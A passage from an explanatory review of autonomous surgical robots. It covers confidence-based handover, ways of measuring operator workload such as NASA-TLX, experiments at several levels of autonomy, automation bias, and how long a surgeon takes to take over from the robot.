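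In surgery, the tissue experiment and STAR's requests for help before difficult stitches also support using the system's confidence. A follow-up study, *Agreement Volatility* (Thompson, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), used changes in an ensemble's agreement to decide both when to call the operator and when the robot should resume. Its system relied on human intervention 10% less than one that used only the amount of disagreement.

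The most serious objection is that a robot can be wrong while reporting high confidence. The copies in an ensemble learn from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake. Zollo and Zemel also found that confidence could stay high after a robot had failed beyond recovery, because it applied only to the next movement and not to the whole task. In their simulations, calibration was usually best around the middle of a task.

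Hard limits offer some protection because they apply however confident the robot is. Empleo and colleagues defined an egg-shaped region around the wound that the needle tip could not leave once a stitch had begun. The limit kept the tip inside when they applied it to a recorded movement, but their simulator was too slow to test it live. Someone also has to put the boundary in the right place, and cable-driven arms like the da Vinci's do not always measure their own position accurately.

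Confidence also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do, and its meaning depends on how success is defined. In the catheter experiment, a run succeeded if the instrument reached its target, and the researchers did not measure the force on the vessel wall or check for perforation. A robot's high confidence of success could therefore be justified even if it damaged the vein.

Raising the threshold for dangerous steps, as in the earlier table, accounts for severity, but showing that a robot meets a high threshold takes a lot of data. A robot would need 42 successes in a row to show, at the usual 5% significance level, that its success rate is above 93%, the threshold for an ordinary stitch. It would need 119 in a row to show a rate above 97.5%, the threshold beside a major blood vessel. Overall averages are a poor substitute for such tests, and *Current validation practice undermines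 surgical AI development* (2025) points out that the choice of performance measure can hide failures in short, critical steps such as clipping a vessel.

Confidence-based control may also hand over to the surgeon at the hardest moment, because the robot is most likely to request help when the anatomy is unusual or the view is poor, which makes the task harder for the surgeon too. A three-second warning leaves little time to understand what has gone wrong, and an alarm after the needle has slipped leaves even less. It's better to prompt the surgeon before a step begins, as STAR did, while the needle is still outside the tissue, but this doesn't help if the problem appears halfway through.

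A more cautious rule is to let confidence lower the robot's autonomy but never raise it. The surgeon would set the maximum, low confidence would slow or stop the robot, and only the surgeon could restore the previous level. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) applies part of this idea to surgical force sensors by triggering an emergency stop if the estimated force becomes too uncertain. Because calibration still depends so much on test conditions, this rule is safer than letting confidence give the robot more control. An overconfident robot would have no more autonomy than the surgeon had already allowed.

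Lowering autonomy can still be dangerous if the automatic response is wrong. The catheter robot withdrew the guidewire when its risk estimate stayed above 80% for six steps, but the researchers did not compare this with leaving the wire in place. They acknowledge that withdrawal could prolong the procedure or make the wire touch the vessel wall repeatedly. Stopping with a needle halfway through tissue could also cause harm if the tissue keeps moving.

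Responsibility is hard to settle when a robot reports high confidence and damages an artery without first prompting the surgeon to step in. The surgeon may never have had a clear decision to make, the hospital may have chosen the confidence threshold for a prompt, and the manufacturer may have calibrated the system on patients unlike this one. Requiring the surgeon to approve each risky step would make it clearer who decided to proceed, but it would also add work, and automation bias could turn the approval into a formality.

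## Operator workload: how it is measured and what experiments found

Approving steps, answering alarms and taking over from the robot all take effort. Researchers usually measure this effort by asking the operator about it afterwards, most often with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). According to *Breaking Down the Barriers* (2024), a study of remotely controlled robots, Sandra Hart developed the questionnaire at NASA's Ames Research Center in 1988, and it is now the main workload measure in that field.

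### The NASA-TLX questionnaire

The operator finishes a task and rates it on six scales. The operator then goes through the scales in pairs and picks, from each pair, the one that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picked it, from 0 to 5, so the weights always add up to 15. The score is the weighted mean:

workload = sum of (weight × rating) / 15

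Here is an example for a surgeon who has just supervised a robot placing a row of stitches. The ratings and weights are invented.

| Scale | Question | Rating (0–20) | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How mentally demanding was the task? | 14 | 4 | 56 |
| Physical demand | How physically demanding was it? | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How rushed was the pace? | 8 | 2 | 16 |
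| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is perfect, 20 is failure) | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work to do that well? | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged were you? | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Total | | | 15 | 156 |

The score is 156 / 15 = 10.4 out of 20, or 52 on the equally common scale of 0 to 100. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the unweighted average of the ratings, known as the raw NASA-TLX. For this surgeon it would be 53 / 6, or about 8.8. The weighted score is higher because the surgeon gave no weight to physical demand, which had the lowest rating.

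Workload scores from different papers are rarely comparable. Some use a scale of 0 to 20 and others 0 to 100, while the study of the suction assistant triggered by mental load added up six ten-point ratings. *Investigating workload and usability of remote magnetic navigation for catheter ablation* reversed the scale, so its average score rose from 45.8 to 72.4 when the workload fell. It is more reliable to compare two ways of doing a task within one study, with the same people.

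Even then, people judge a new device against the one they know. *A novel gaze-controlled flexible robotized endoscope; preliminary trial and report* notes that endoscopists' ratings may reflect their experience with the conventional instrument, so the trial included people without that experience. Participants also know when they are getting help and may expect it to make the task easier. Because they fill in the questionnaire at the end, a single score can hide a few seconds of high workload after a sudden handover.

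SURG-TLX is a version of the NASA-TLX for surgeons. It keeps mental, physical and temporal demand but replaces performance, effort and frustration with task complexity, situational stress and distractions. The surgeon still compares the scales in pairs, as *Identification of Cognitive Workload during Surgical Tasks with Multimodal Deep Learning* (2022) describes. The new scales suit an operating room, where phone calls and questions can interrupt the surgeon. But a study of autonomy that uses SURG-TLX has no frustration scale, the scale on which some of the robots described below did worst.

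### Measuring workload without asking

Researchers can also measure what the operator's body and hands are doing, or how much attention the operator has to spare.

| Measure | What it picks up | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second task done at the same time | Spare attention | Physical strain that leaves the mind free |
| Pupil size | Moment-to-moment mental effort | The cause, since pupils also react to the brightness of the screen |
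| Heart rate | Stress and exertion | Which of the two it is |
| EEG | Brain activity associated with mental load | The reason for the load; eye and muscle movements also disturb the signal |
| Muscle activity | Strain in particular muscles | Thinking and watching |
| Hand motion | Distance moved, and how often the operator clutches | Watching with still hands |
| Work time | Time spent controlling the instruments | Watching |
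| Intervention count | Corrections and takeovers | Watching, and deciding to leave the robot alone |

The last three measures can all fall to zero while a surgeon sits still and closely watches a needle beside an artery. This is the main weakness of the work-time and intervention figures for the suturing robot STAR. Manfredi and colleagues write that automation may reduce the work of perceiving and moving while adding to the work of supervising, coordinating and monitoring the system. A study that counts only movements will therefore record the reduction but miss the added work.

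A second task is better suited to detecting the effort of watching. *Gaze-Assisted Supervisory Control for Lunar Robotic Arm Teleoperation Under Concurrent Monitoring* (2026), a study from outside surgery, had people operate a robot arm while they also monitored something else. It calculated the slowdown as the dual-task cost:

dual-task cost = (time with second task − time without it) / time without it × 100%

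If placing an object takes 60 seconds alone and 75 seconds with the monitoring, for example, the slowdown is 25%. On average, people slowed down less when they supervised the arm than when they drove it with a joystick. Their raw NASA-TLX scores were lower too, at 18.3 compared with 32.5.

However, completion time is a flawed measure when the robot sets the pace, because the task takes about as long whether or not the operator is watching. Planting an occasional robot error and timing how long the operator takes to notice it would be more informative. In a real operation, both the planted error and the extra task could endanger the patient, so these methods belong in simulators.

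The questionnaire can also measure the effort of watching if researchers give it to the person who watches, but they don't always do so. *Reimagining partial thickness keratoplasty* (2024) used ex vivo tissue to test a robot that inserts a needle into the cornea, the clear front of the eye. Teleoperation reduced the surgeon's mental demand to 7.5 out of 20, from 12.5 freehand and 12.0 with sensor guidance. The other five scales did not change significantly. The robot was designed to work autonomously, but the surgeon filled in the questionnaire only after trials with a human operator.

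### From manual to autonomous needle positioning

The same gap appears in one of the few experiments to cover the whole range of autonomy. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of touching a needle to the retina of an artificial eye. In vitreoretinal surgery, the surgeon holds an instrument in one hand and a light guide in the other to illuminate the inside of the eye. Hand tremor averages about 100 micrometres, which is more than the width of some of the blood vessels involved.

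- In manual mode, the surgeon held the needle and the light.
- In teleoperation, two robot arms held them, and the surgeon moved each arm with a separate hand control.
- In what the researchers call shared autonomy, the surgeon moved only the needle. The robot moved the light when necessary to keep it within 8 mm of the needle's tip and shining on it.
- In full autonomy, the robot moved both. It estimated the needle's height above the retina from the gap between the tip and its shadow.

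"Shared autonomy" here means that the surgeon and the robot steered different instruments, whereas in shared control they would steer the same one. In all three robotic modes, virtual fixtures kept the light from touching the retina or the needle.

Six surgeons, each with more than ten years of experience in retinal surgery, used the first three modes. They had to touch five painted dots in a set order, as quickly and accurately as possible, and did this five times in each mode. They looked at a flat monitor in every mode so that the view was equally good. The table gives the medians. The figures for full autonomy come from a separate experiment, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly with the surgeons' results.

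| Measure | Manual | Teleoperation | Shared autonomy | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–20) | 12.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 | Not measured |
| Distance from centre of target (micrometres) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Average force on retina (millinewtons) | 25 | 61 | 38 | 49 |
| Time (seconds) | 46 | 72 | 75 | 257 |

The surgeons' workload hardly changed across their three modes, and an overall test found no significant difference in workload or any other measure. Error halved, but this difference was significant only in a follow-up comparison of manual mode with shared autonomy.

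The effect of shared autonomy varied considerably among the six surgeons. Four had a lower workload score with shared autonomy than in manual mode. One surgeon's score fell from 13.5 to 4.0, while another's rose from 13.0 to 13.7. The surgeons also disagreed about what makes work hard. In the pairwise comparisons, two gave time pressure the maximum weight of 5, and three gave it no weight. If two of these surgeons had given the invented ratings above, their weights would have produced scores of 9.6 and 7.7, a difference twice as large as the one between the manual and shared-autonomy medians.

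The effect was most likely small because the robot took over a task that the surgeons rarely had to do. They commented that they hardly needed to move the light during teleoperation because the dots were close together. They also said they needed more time to get used to the robot. The paper is inconsistent about how tense they felt. Its table of comments lists more tension in manual mode, but its discussion reports more in the robotic modes. All the surgeons did the manual trials last because changing the equipment took a long time. By then they had more practice with the dots but may also have been tired.

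The force measurements are a reason not to treat workload as a stand-in for safety. Three surgeons worked quickly and three worked gently, and this difference was larger with the robot. One of the fast surgeons pressed on the retina with 27 millinewtons of force by hand and 219 with teleoperation, but reported a slightly lower workload with teleoperation. Among the gentle surgeons, the force with shared autonomy was within about 8 millinewtons of the force by hand.

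Marinho and colleagues also studied how quickly beginners improve. Twelve engineering students, four in each of the first three modes, attempted the task ten times without any practice beforehand. For each mode, the researchers fitted a curve to the students' median scores:

score on attempt x = B + C / x^b

B is the plateau that a student would approach with endless practice, C is how far above the plateau the student starts, and b is the learning rate. Suppose two groups start with a workload of 14 and have a plateau of 6, so C is 8. On the fourth attempt, the workload is 6 + 8/4 = 8 for a group with a learning rate of 1, and 6 + 8/2 = 10 for a group with a rate of 0.5.

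The students' workload and error fell significantly faster with shared autonomy than in manual mode. They also found it easier to learn to do the task quickly with shared autonomy than with teleoperation. But the levels at which the curves plateaued did not differ significantly. Shared autonomy may therefore have made beginners comfortable sooner without making the task easier in the long run, though each curve is based on only four people.

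In full autonomy, the robot needed seven runs to produce five successes. The other two failed because of problems such as bubbles on the needle's tip and damage to the painted surface, which disrupted the image processing. Marinho and colleagues attribute these failures to repeated use of the same eye model rather than to their control method. In the five successful runs, the needle stopped short of the retina at 8 of the 25 targets. The robot was slow and spent 58% of its time moving sideways at about 0.2 mm per second to get above the targets. Marinho and colleagues did not record how demanding it was to supervise the needle for more than four minutes.

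### Automating the camera and the suction

If help with the light made little difference because there was little to do, help with a more troublesome task, such as moving the endoscopic camera, should make more difference. In most robotic operations, the surgeon has to stop using the instruments, move the camera and then start again.

Colan and colleagues describe several systems that adjust the camera automatically, and most of the workload results are favourable. In a 2020 study by Da Col and colleagues, a camera that followed the instruments reduced NASA-TLX scores and gave users the most confidence. In 2023, Pasini and colleagues used gesture recognition to adjust the camera during suturing, which significantly reduced both workload and motion sickness. A 2024 system by Chen and colleagues, which changed how it tracked according to the phase of the task, lowered workload among ten participants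 and cut task time by about a quarter. All three tests used phantoms.

Automated suction has had similar results. In a 2021 phantom study, the Purdue team's suction assistant reduced workload even without its mental-load trigger, and participants also clutched less often. Like camera control, suction requires the surgeon to interrupt one task to do another.

These favourable results come from a selective group of papers. Colan and colleagues read 96 papers in full and excluded 41 because they reported nothing about human factors. Researchers who measure workload may also be more likely to publish when it falls.

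Banks, Moore and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *AutoCam*. Their robot holds a second camera, in addition to the usual endoscope, and moves it to keep an object in view. Six novices used a da Vinci research robot to guide a ring along a bent wire without touching the wire. They did this with the endoscope alone, with a stationary second camera and with the autonomous second camera. The order of these conditions varied, and the novices practised five times before the five recorded trials in each.

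| Average | Endoscope only | Stationary second camera | Autonomous second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 79.8 | 70.6 | 74.3 |
| Collisions with the wire | 19.3 | 21.7 | 24.5 |
| Total time touching the wire (seconds) | 22.1 | 20.3 | 34.9 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and neither were the differences in NASA-TLX ratings. With the autonomous camera, the novices reported less physical demand and time pressure, but about the same mental demand and effort. They were more frustrated than in either of the other conditions, and rated their performance lower than with the endoscope alone.

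The main difference from the earlier camera systems is that AutoCam did not relieve the novices of any task. Nobody had to move the endoscope by hand in any of the three conditions, so the autonomous camera added a second picture to watch. The novices also had to steer from a viewpoint that kept moving. Banks and colleagues wanted to show that people could operate from this view about as well as from the usual one, and did not expect novices to improve. In a fairer test of the automation, people would move the second camera themselves in one condition and the robot would move it in another.

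The best evidence about camera views comes from real operations, although it does not involve a robot. *Action-grounded tissue affordance enables anticipatory auto-framing that lowers surgeon cognitive workload* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that predicts where the surgeon is about to work, then crops and enlarges the endoscope's picture to keep that spot in the middle. A human assistant still holds the camera.

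In 12 pairs of gallbladder removals, the software lowered the surgeons' workload on questionnaires and on physiological measures, including EEG and pupil size. The surgeons also gave the assistant fewer spoken instructions. Agreement among these measures is more convincing than a questionnaire alone, because a surgeon who merely likes the software has less influence over pupil size than over questionnaire answers. Counting instructions also captures the work of directing a colleague, which NASA-TLX does not measure directly.

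Gu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the benefit. An assistant has to guess what the surgeon wants to see, and the surgeon notices a wrong guess only once the picture is off target. In their recordings of earlier operations, the assistant's gaze lagged about 0.2 seconds behind the surgeon's, while the software's predictions had almost no lag.

### Three ways of steering a colonoscope

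Colonoscopy allows a more direct comparison of degrees of autonomy, because the same robot can do more or less of the steering. In *Enabling the future of colonoscopy with intelligent and autonomous magnetic manipulation*, Martin, Scaglioni and colleagues (2020) tested an endoscope with a small magnet in its tip. A robot arm outside the body moves a larger magnet, which pulls the tip through the bowel.

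In direct operation, the user moves the outer magnet and has to work out how the tip will respond. In assisted teleoperation, the user steers the tip using its camera image, and the software calculates how to move the magnet. In semi-autonomous navigation, the software finds the centre of the bowel in the image and steers towards it, while the user watches and can override it. The researchers place these modes at autonomy levels 0, 1 and 3.

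Ten people with no endoscopy experience tried to navigate the full length of a phantom colon within 20 minutes, five times in each mode. Two other novices then used the system in two living pigs. The workload figures are raw NASA-TLX scores out of 100.

| Measure | Direct operation | Assisted teleoperation | Semi-autonomous navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom: successful attempts | 29 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
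| Phantom: average time when successful | 11 min 8 s | 4 min 6 s | 4 min 14 s |
| Phantom: workload | 71 | 25 | 17 |
| Pigs: workload | 60 | 18 | 19 |

Workload fell by 54 points in the phantom, but 46 of those points came from the change to assisted teleoperation, in which the user still steered the whole time. Most of the benefit therefore came from controls that did what the user expected. With direct operation, the same joystick movement could have different effects depending on where the two magnets were, which seemed random to users.

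Letting the software steer as well reduced workload by a further 8 points in the phantom but did not reduce it in the pigs. In the pigs, the two users reported less effort with semi-autonomous navigation than with assisted teleoperation (10 compared with 19), but more frustration (28 compared with 18) and more time pressure. They also took longer to reach the target. The ratings come from only two people, but they fit the idea that supervising a robot replaces one kind of demand with another.

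Practice may account for some of the improvement in the phantom, since all ten users went through the modes in the same order. The results are also weak evidence about trained endoscopists, because none took part. In the pigs, a conventional endoscope scored 60, the same as direct operation, but an expert would probably have found the conventional endoscope much easier to use.

Martin and colleagues suggest that semi-autonomous navigation was less demanding because users could monitor the system instead. Monitoring was light work in this experiment, because the software steered 91% of the time in the phantom and users only had to reach the far end, without searching for polyps. In the pigs, a veterinary surgeon continuously checked that the procedure was safe, so some of the monitoring effort shifted to a person whose workload nobody measured.

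### Robotic and laparoscopic surgery as a baseline

Most studies of workload in real operations compare robotic surgery with laparoscopic surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with hand-held instruments. The surgeon controls every movement in both, so these studies measure the effect of the console and the hinged instruments, not the effect of autonomy. They still provide a useful baseline.

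*Robotic intracorporeal anastomosis enhances technical precision while reducing surgeon cognitive load* (Leang, Lourensz and colleagues, 2026) covers 109 gastric bypass operations by eight experienced surgeons in Australia. After joining the stomach to the bowel, the surgeon completed the NASA-TLX questionnaire for that step. The average workload score was 26.4 out of 100 for robotic operations and 41.4 for laparoscopic ones. This 15-point gap was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between surgeons (p = 0.17). Of the questionnaire's six scales, only frustration was significantly lower with the robot.

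Workload differed greatly between surgeons. One surgeon's averaged 10.4 with the robot and 53.8 without it, while another's averaged 50.2 and 47.6. Leang and colleagues did find significantly lower workload with the robot when they analysed first-time and repeat operations separately. But those comparisons did not account for differences between surgeons, so they may partly reflect who performed which operations. Leang and colleagues also report that the robot reduced mental demand in repeat operations, but their table shows higher mental demand with the robot, at 104 compared with 67 on a weighted scale of 0 to 500.

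The physical benefits of the console are better established. *Redefining surgical ergonomics* (Cook, Vasdev and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies in urology. Surgeons generally reported less discomfort in robotic surgery than in laparoscopic surgery, and sensors on their skin recorded less muscle activity. Some had new complaints, particularly eye strain and a stiff neck from bending over the viewer. In one study of kidney donation, the bedside assistant exerted several parts of the body more in robotic operations than in other kinds, although the exertion was still low.

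Experiments on autonomy should compare autonomous robots with teleoperated ones. If researchers compare an autonomous robot only with laparoscopic surgery, they may attribute to autonomy benefits that come from the operator being comfortably seated.

### Which help lowers workload, and for whom

The evidence is strongest for two kinds of help. The first is automating a chore that interrupts the main task, such as moving the camera or suctioning blood. Several independent teams have found lower workload with it, so the effect is probably real, at least for simple tasks on phantoms. The second is making awkward controls behave as the user expects, as in assisted colonoscopy. The difference in the colonoscopy experiment is probably too large to be explained by practice alone, but the experiment used only one robot, and its manual mode was unusually difficult.

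Guidance alone can also reduce workload. In *Critical Anatomy-Preserving & Terrain-Augmenting Navigation (CAPTAiN)* (2025), 11 people performed simulated spine surgery with and without a navigation system that guided them but moved nothing. Guidance reduced their mental demand from 14.4 to 9.1 out of 20, as well as their effort and frustration. Some of the benefit of a robot that both guides and moves may therefore come from the guidance, so experiments need a guidance-only condition to separate the two effects.

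Beginners seem to benefit more than experts. *Task segmentation based on transition state clustering for surgical robot assistance* tested a system that triggered a tool's movements according to the stage of the task. Workload fell by about 27%, but all four participants were untrained. *Development and Evaluation of an Ergonomically Optimized Scope‐Holder for Flexible Endoscopy* tested a purely mechanical aid on 26 people with different backgrounds. The aid significantly lowered workload for people outside medicine but not for practising endoscopists. In a 2021 test of an automatic camera on ex vivo tissue, Da Col and colleagues also found that less experienced surgeons benefited more. Experts can often already do the awkward parts of their work without much thought, so a machine has less workload to relieve.

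The evidence is weaker for trained surgeons, who are the people who would use these robots on patients. The six surgeons in the needle experiment reported no clear reduction in workload. Results from operations with automatic framing are encouraging, but those operations involved no robot.

Which part of a task is automated may matter as much as how much of it is automated. In a simulation by Scheikl and colleagues, included in a review by Colan and colleagues, a person and software shared a cutting task. People found the cautery tool about twice as demanding to control as the gripper. The teams also had fewer collisions when the software controlled the cautery tool and the person controlled the gripper.

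There is little evidence that workload keeps falling as a robot takes over more of the task. Workload kept falling in the phantom colon tests but not in the pig tests. In the needle-driving experiment by Fontanelli's team, workload was lowest with supervised control, but most participants preferred a method that kept them involved in controlling the needle's movement.

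## The surgeon as supervisor of an autonomous robot

When a robot carries out a task by itself, the surgeon supervises it, watching for errors and taking over if necessary. Patients tend to expect this arrangement to make surgery safer. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, participants commonly thought that semi-autonomous robots would tire surgeons less, and some linked the reduced fatigue to fewer errors.

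Reducing the surgeon's workload would make robotic surgery safer if surgeons made errors because they had too much to do, and if they spent the attention they saved on the patient. But workload may also fall because the surgeon has stopped following what the needle is doing. A workload questionnaire would give a low score in both cases, and the difference would appear only when something went wrong.

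### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, but much of its argument also applies to a suturing robot.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to people. The robot would sew the easy stitches and the surgeon would sew those in torn or bleeding tissue, so the surgeon would lose the practice that easy stitches provide. Physical skills fade without use, especially fine control of the timing and strength of movements. An expert surgeon who has only watched for a long time may therefore perform more like a beginner when the robot needs help, even though those moments require the most expertise.

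The surgeon would also know less about the current operation. People who control a process by hand build up a picture of what it has been doing and what it will do next. According to Bainbridge, plant operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over the controls to form this picture, but a surgeon who takes over halfway through a stitch has only seconds to do so.

Keeping attention on the robot is also a problem. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Surgeons might last longer, because a moving needle is more interesting than a steady dial. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between becoming less alert while monitoring an autopilot and ceasing to engage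 with the task.

A capable robot can also hide a growing problem. If the tissue slowly slips, the robot may keep correcting for it until it no longer can, and only then alert the surgeon. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

Surgeons can lose track of their surroundings even when they control every movement. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons absorbed in the console may block out the room, and that the robot's arms often collide as a result. The bedside team can also disengage, because the surgeon controls more of the instruments and the team has less to do.

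### Experiments on automation outside surgery

Bainbridge argued that these effects occur but did not measure how large they are. Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tried to measure them by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They calculated how consistently each result rose or fell as automation increased. A value of +1 means it always rose, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

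| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people understood the situation less well and performed worse after a failure. Results varied widely between experiments. Workload fell in six, rose in two and did not change in four, and the average reduction was only borderline statistically significant.

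The trade-off seemed steepest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In surgery, this would be the difference between software that outlines a tumour and a robot that decides where to cut. For experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of those six experiments appear to have measured such performance, and Onnasch co-authored both. The boundary is plausible but needs more evidence.

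The experiments covered fields such as aviation, air traffic control, drones and spaceflight, and most participants were students. None involved surgery, so applying the results to surgeons is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the explanation depends on general features of attention and practice. Two of the experiments involved robots or robot arms, and in both, more automation went with lower workload and worse situation awareness.

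There are also reasons for caution in applying these experiments to surgery. Surgeons train for years and work in a team that might notice an error. The experiments also tested complete breakdowns, whereas a surgical robot may fail partially, for example by placing a stitch slightly too close to the edge. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex real work at all, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones.

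### Surgeons judging AI suggestions

Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested surgeons more directly in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* in 2026. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays that suggested where to cut. The researchers had made the overlays themselves, and some were wrong. The surgeons decided whether to believe each suggestion.

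The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, but not well. They also rejected almost a quarter of the correct overlays, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

The acceptance rate alone does not show how often automation bias led surgeons to accept the wrong line. Surgeons can disagree about where to cut, and some might have chosen the same wrong line without the overlay. The overlay's effect is the difference between the lines surgeons choose with it and those they would have chosen without it.

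Surgeons viewing still frames also couldn't check a suggestion by lifting the tissue, moving the camera or waiting for the view to clear, as they could in an operation. In a real operation, concern for the patient might make them more careful, but having less time to think might make them less careful. Mock overlays can't show how often a real system would be wrong or whether its errors would be as easy to spot. The experiment shows that a surgeon's approval is not a dependable check, but it didn't test how well a surgeon would notice a moving robot going wrong.

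Experience may help a surgeon catch a robot's errors, but probably not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were accurate 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

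*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study that compared clinicians' final decisions with their earlier ones. In 6% of cases, they abandoned a correct decision to follow wrong advice from a computer. This figure is much smaller, partly because it counts only clinicians who had already been right.

### How long a takeover takes

To take over from the robot, the surgeon has to notice the error, understand what has gone wrong, decide what to do and regain control of the instrument. The best available measurements come from industrial robots and driving, and most of them cover only some of these stages.

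In the last stage, the machine can respond much faster than the operator. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) tested a teleoperation console on a living pig, and all 101 pedal commands to connect or disconnect the hand controls took effect within 0.2 seconds. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) had an experienced operator stop an industrial robot and tighten a bolt by remote control. After stopping the robot, the operator took 3 to 10 seconds to gain effective control. This excludes the time needed to notice a fault, because the takeovers were planned. One of the 20 attempts failed when the robot collided with itself and the operator didn't realise.

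Research on self-driving cars usually measures the time from an alarm to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) cites an analysis of 520 cases in which this time averaged 2.72 seconds. Averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and some drivers took far longer than the average. A system designed around the average would therefore give many people too little time.

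In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) turned a da Vinci surgical console into a driving simulator. Fifteen people typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the car drove itself. An alarm then gave them three seconds to avoid a possible collision with a pedestrian. They took 2.70 seconds on average to respond in runs without a collision and 2.82 seconds in runs with one, a negligible difference, so responding quickly was apparently not enough to avoid a collision. In the last two of the four scenarios, participants who had understood the situation better had significantly fewer collisions.

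Drivers can take back control from an automated car before they know what is happening. In *How Does Approaching a Lead Vehicle and Monitoring Request Affect Drivers’ Takeover*, about 18% to 26% of drivers took control before looking back at the road. Fewer than 2.6% did so when an earlier message had told them to start monitoring. A surgical robot could similarly alert the surgeon to monitor closely some time before it might need help.

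Experience can also delay a takeover. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a remote robot stepped in early, while experienced users gave it more time to solve the problem and stepped in closer to failure. Waiting longer can avoid unnecessary interventions, but it would leave less room for error when a surgical robot is working beside an artery.

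The distance that an instrument travels during a delay is

distance = speed × delay

Suppose a robot is moving a needle towards a blood vessel at 5 mm per second when it goes off course. An alarm sounds at once, and the surgeon responds after 2.7 seconds, like the average driver. By then the needle has travelled 5 × 2.7 = 13.5 mm. If the alarm comes a second late, as it did on average with the wrist-camera detector described earlier, the total delay is 3.7 seconds.

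| Speed | Travel in 1 second | Travel in 2.7 seconds | Travel in 3.7 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm per second | 0.2 mm | 0.5 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 1 mm per second | 1 mm | 2.7 mm | 3.7 mm |
| 5 mm per second | 5 mm | 13.5 mm | 18.5 mm |

The slowest speed is roughly the robot's speed in the artificial-eye experiment. Even at that speed, 0.5 mm is about five times the surgeons' typical error with robotic help.

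These distances assume that the arm keeps moving until the surgeon responds. If it stops when the alarm sounds, it avoids most of this travel, and the surgeon has more time to understand the problem. A surgeon who notices an error before the alarm sounds should also be able to stop the arm with one action, without also having to take control of it.

### Remedies and what they cost the surgeon

Requiring approval before each step gives the surgeon time to think before the needle enters the tissue. But the overlay experiment suggests that surgeons would still approve many wrong steps. Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 incisions, of which 50 are wrong, and surgeons judge them as they did in that experiment. They would catch about 20 of the wrong ones, accept the other 30, and reject about 220 correct ones, or 11 for every error caught. These rates would probably change if errors were rarer, but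 they might not improve.

Approval also takes time and effort. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* tested a robot that closed valves. The robot averaged 174 seconds when an operator had to set its route and 104.7 seconds when it worked alone, but it failed to reach its goal more often when alone. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which computer help made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's too. Approval is therefore best kept for a few steps that are hard to reverse.

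Displaying the robot's uncertainty could direct the surgeon's attention to the steps that need it. Thompson and colleagues point out that a surgeon who has to decide unaided when to intervene must monitor the robot constantly and predict its next move, so a good warning would reduce this work. A poor one could make things worse, and *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that a probability shown to two decimal places may look more certain than the data justify.

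Explanations carry a similar risk. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test in which six radiologists read mammograms without AI, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus explanatory heatmaps. The researchers had secretly altered 30% of the recommendations. According to the article's headline, AI can make an error more persuasive. This is only indirect evidence about uncertainty displays, but it is a reason to test them before adding them to what the surgeon has to read.

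Slowing the robot near critical anatomy has a more predictable benefit, since halving the speed halves the distance travelled during a delay. This need not add much time if the slow zone is small. A 60 mm movement at 5 mm per second takes 12 seconds. If the robot covers the last 10 mm at 1 mm per second, the movement takes 20 seconds, but the robot travels 2.7 mm instead of 13.5 mm during a 2.7-second delay near the vessel. The surgeon has to watch for eight more seconds, which adds up over many movements. The control system also needs the vessel's location, and moving slowly does not protect tissue that the instrument is already pulling too hard.

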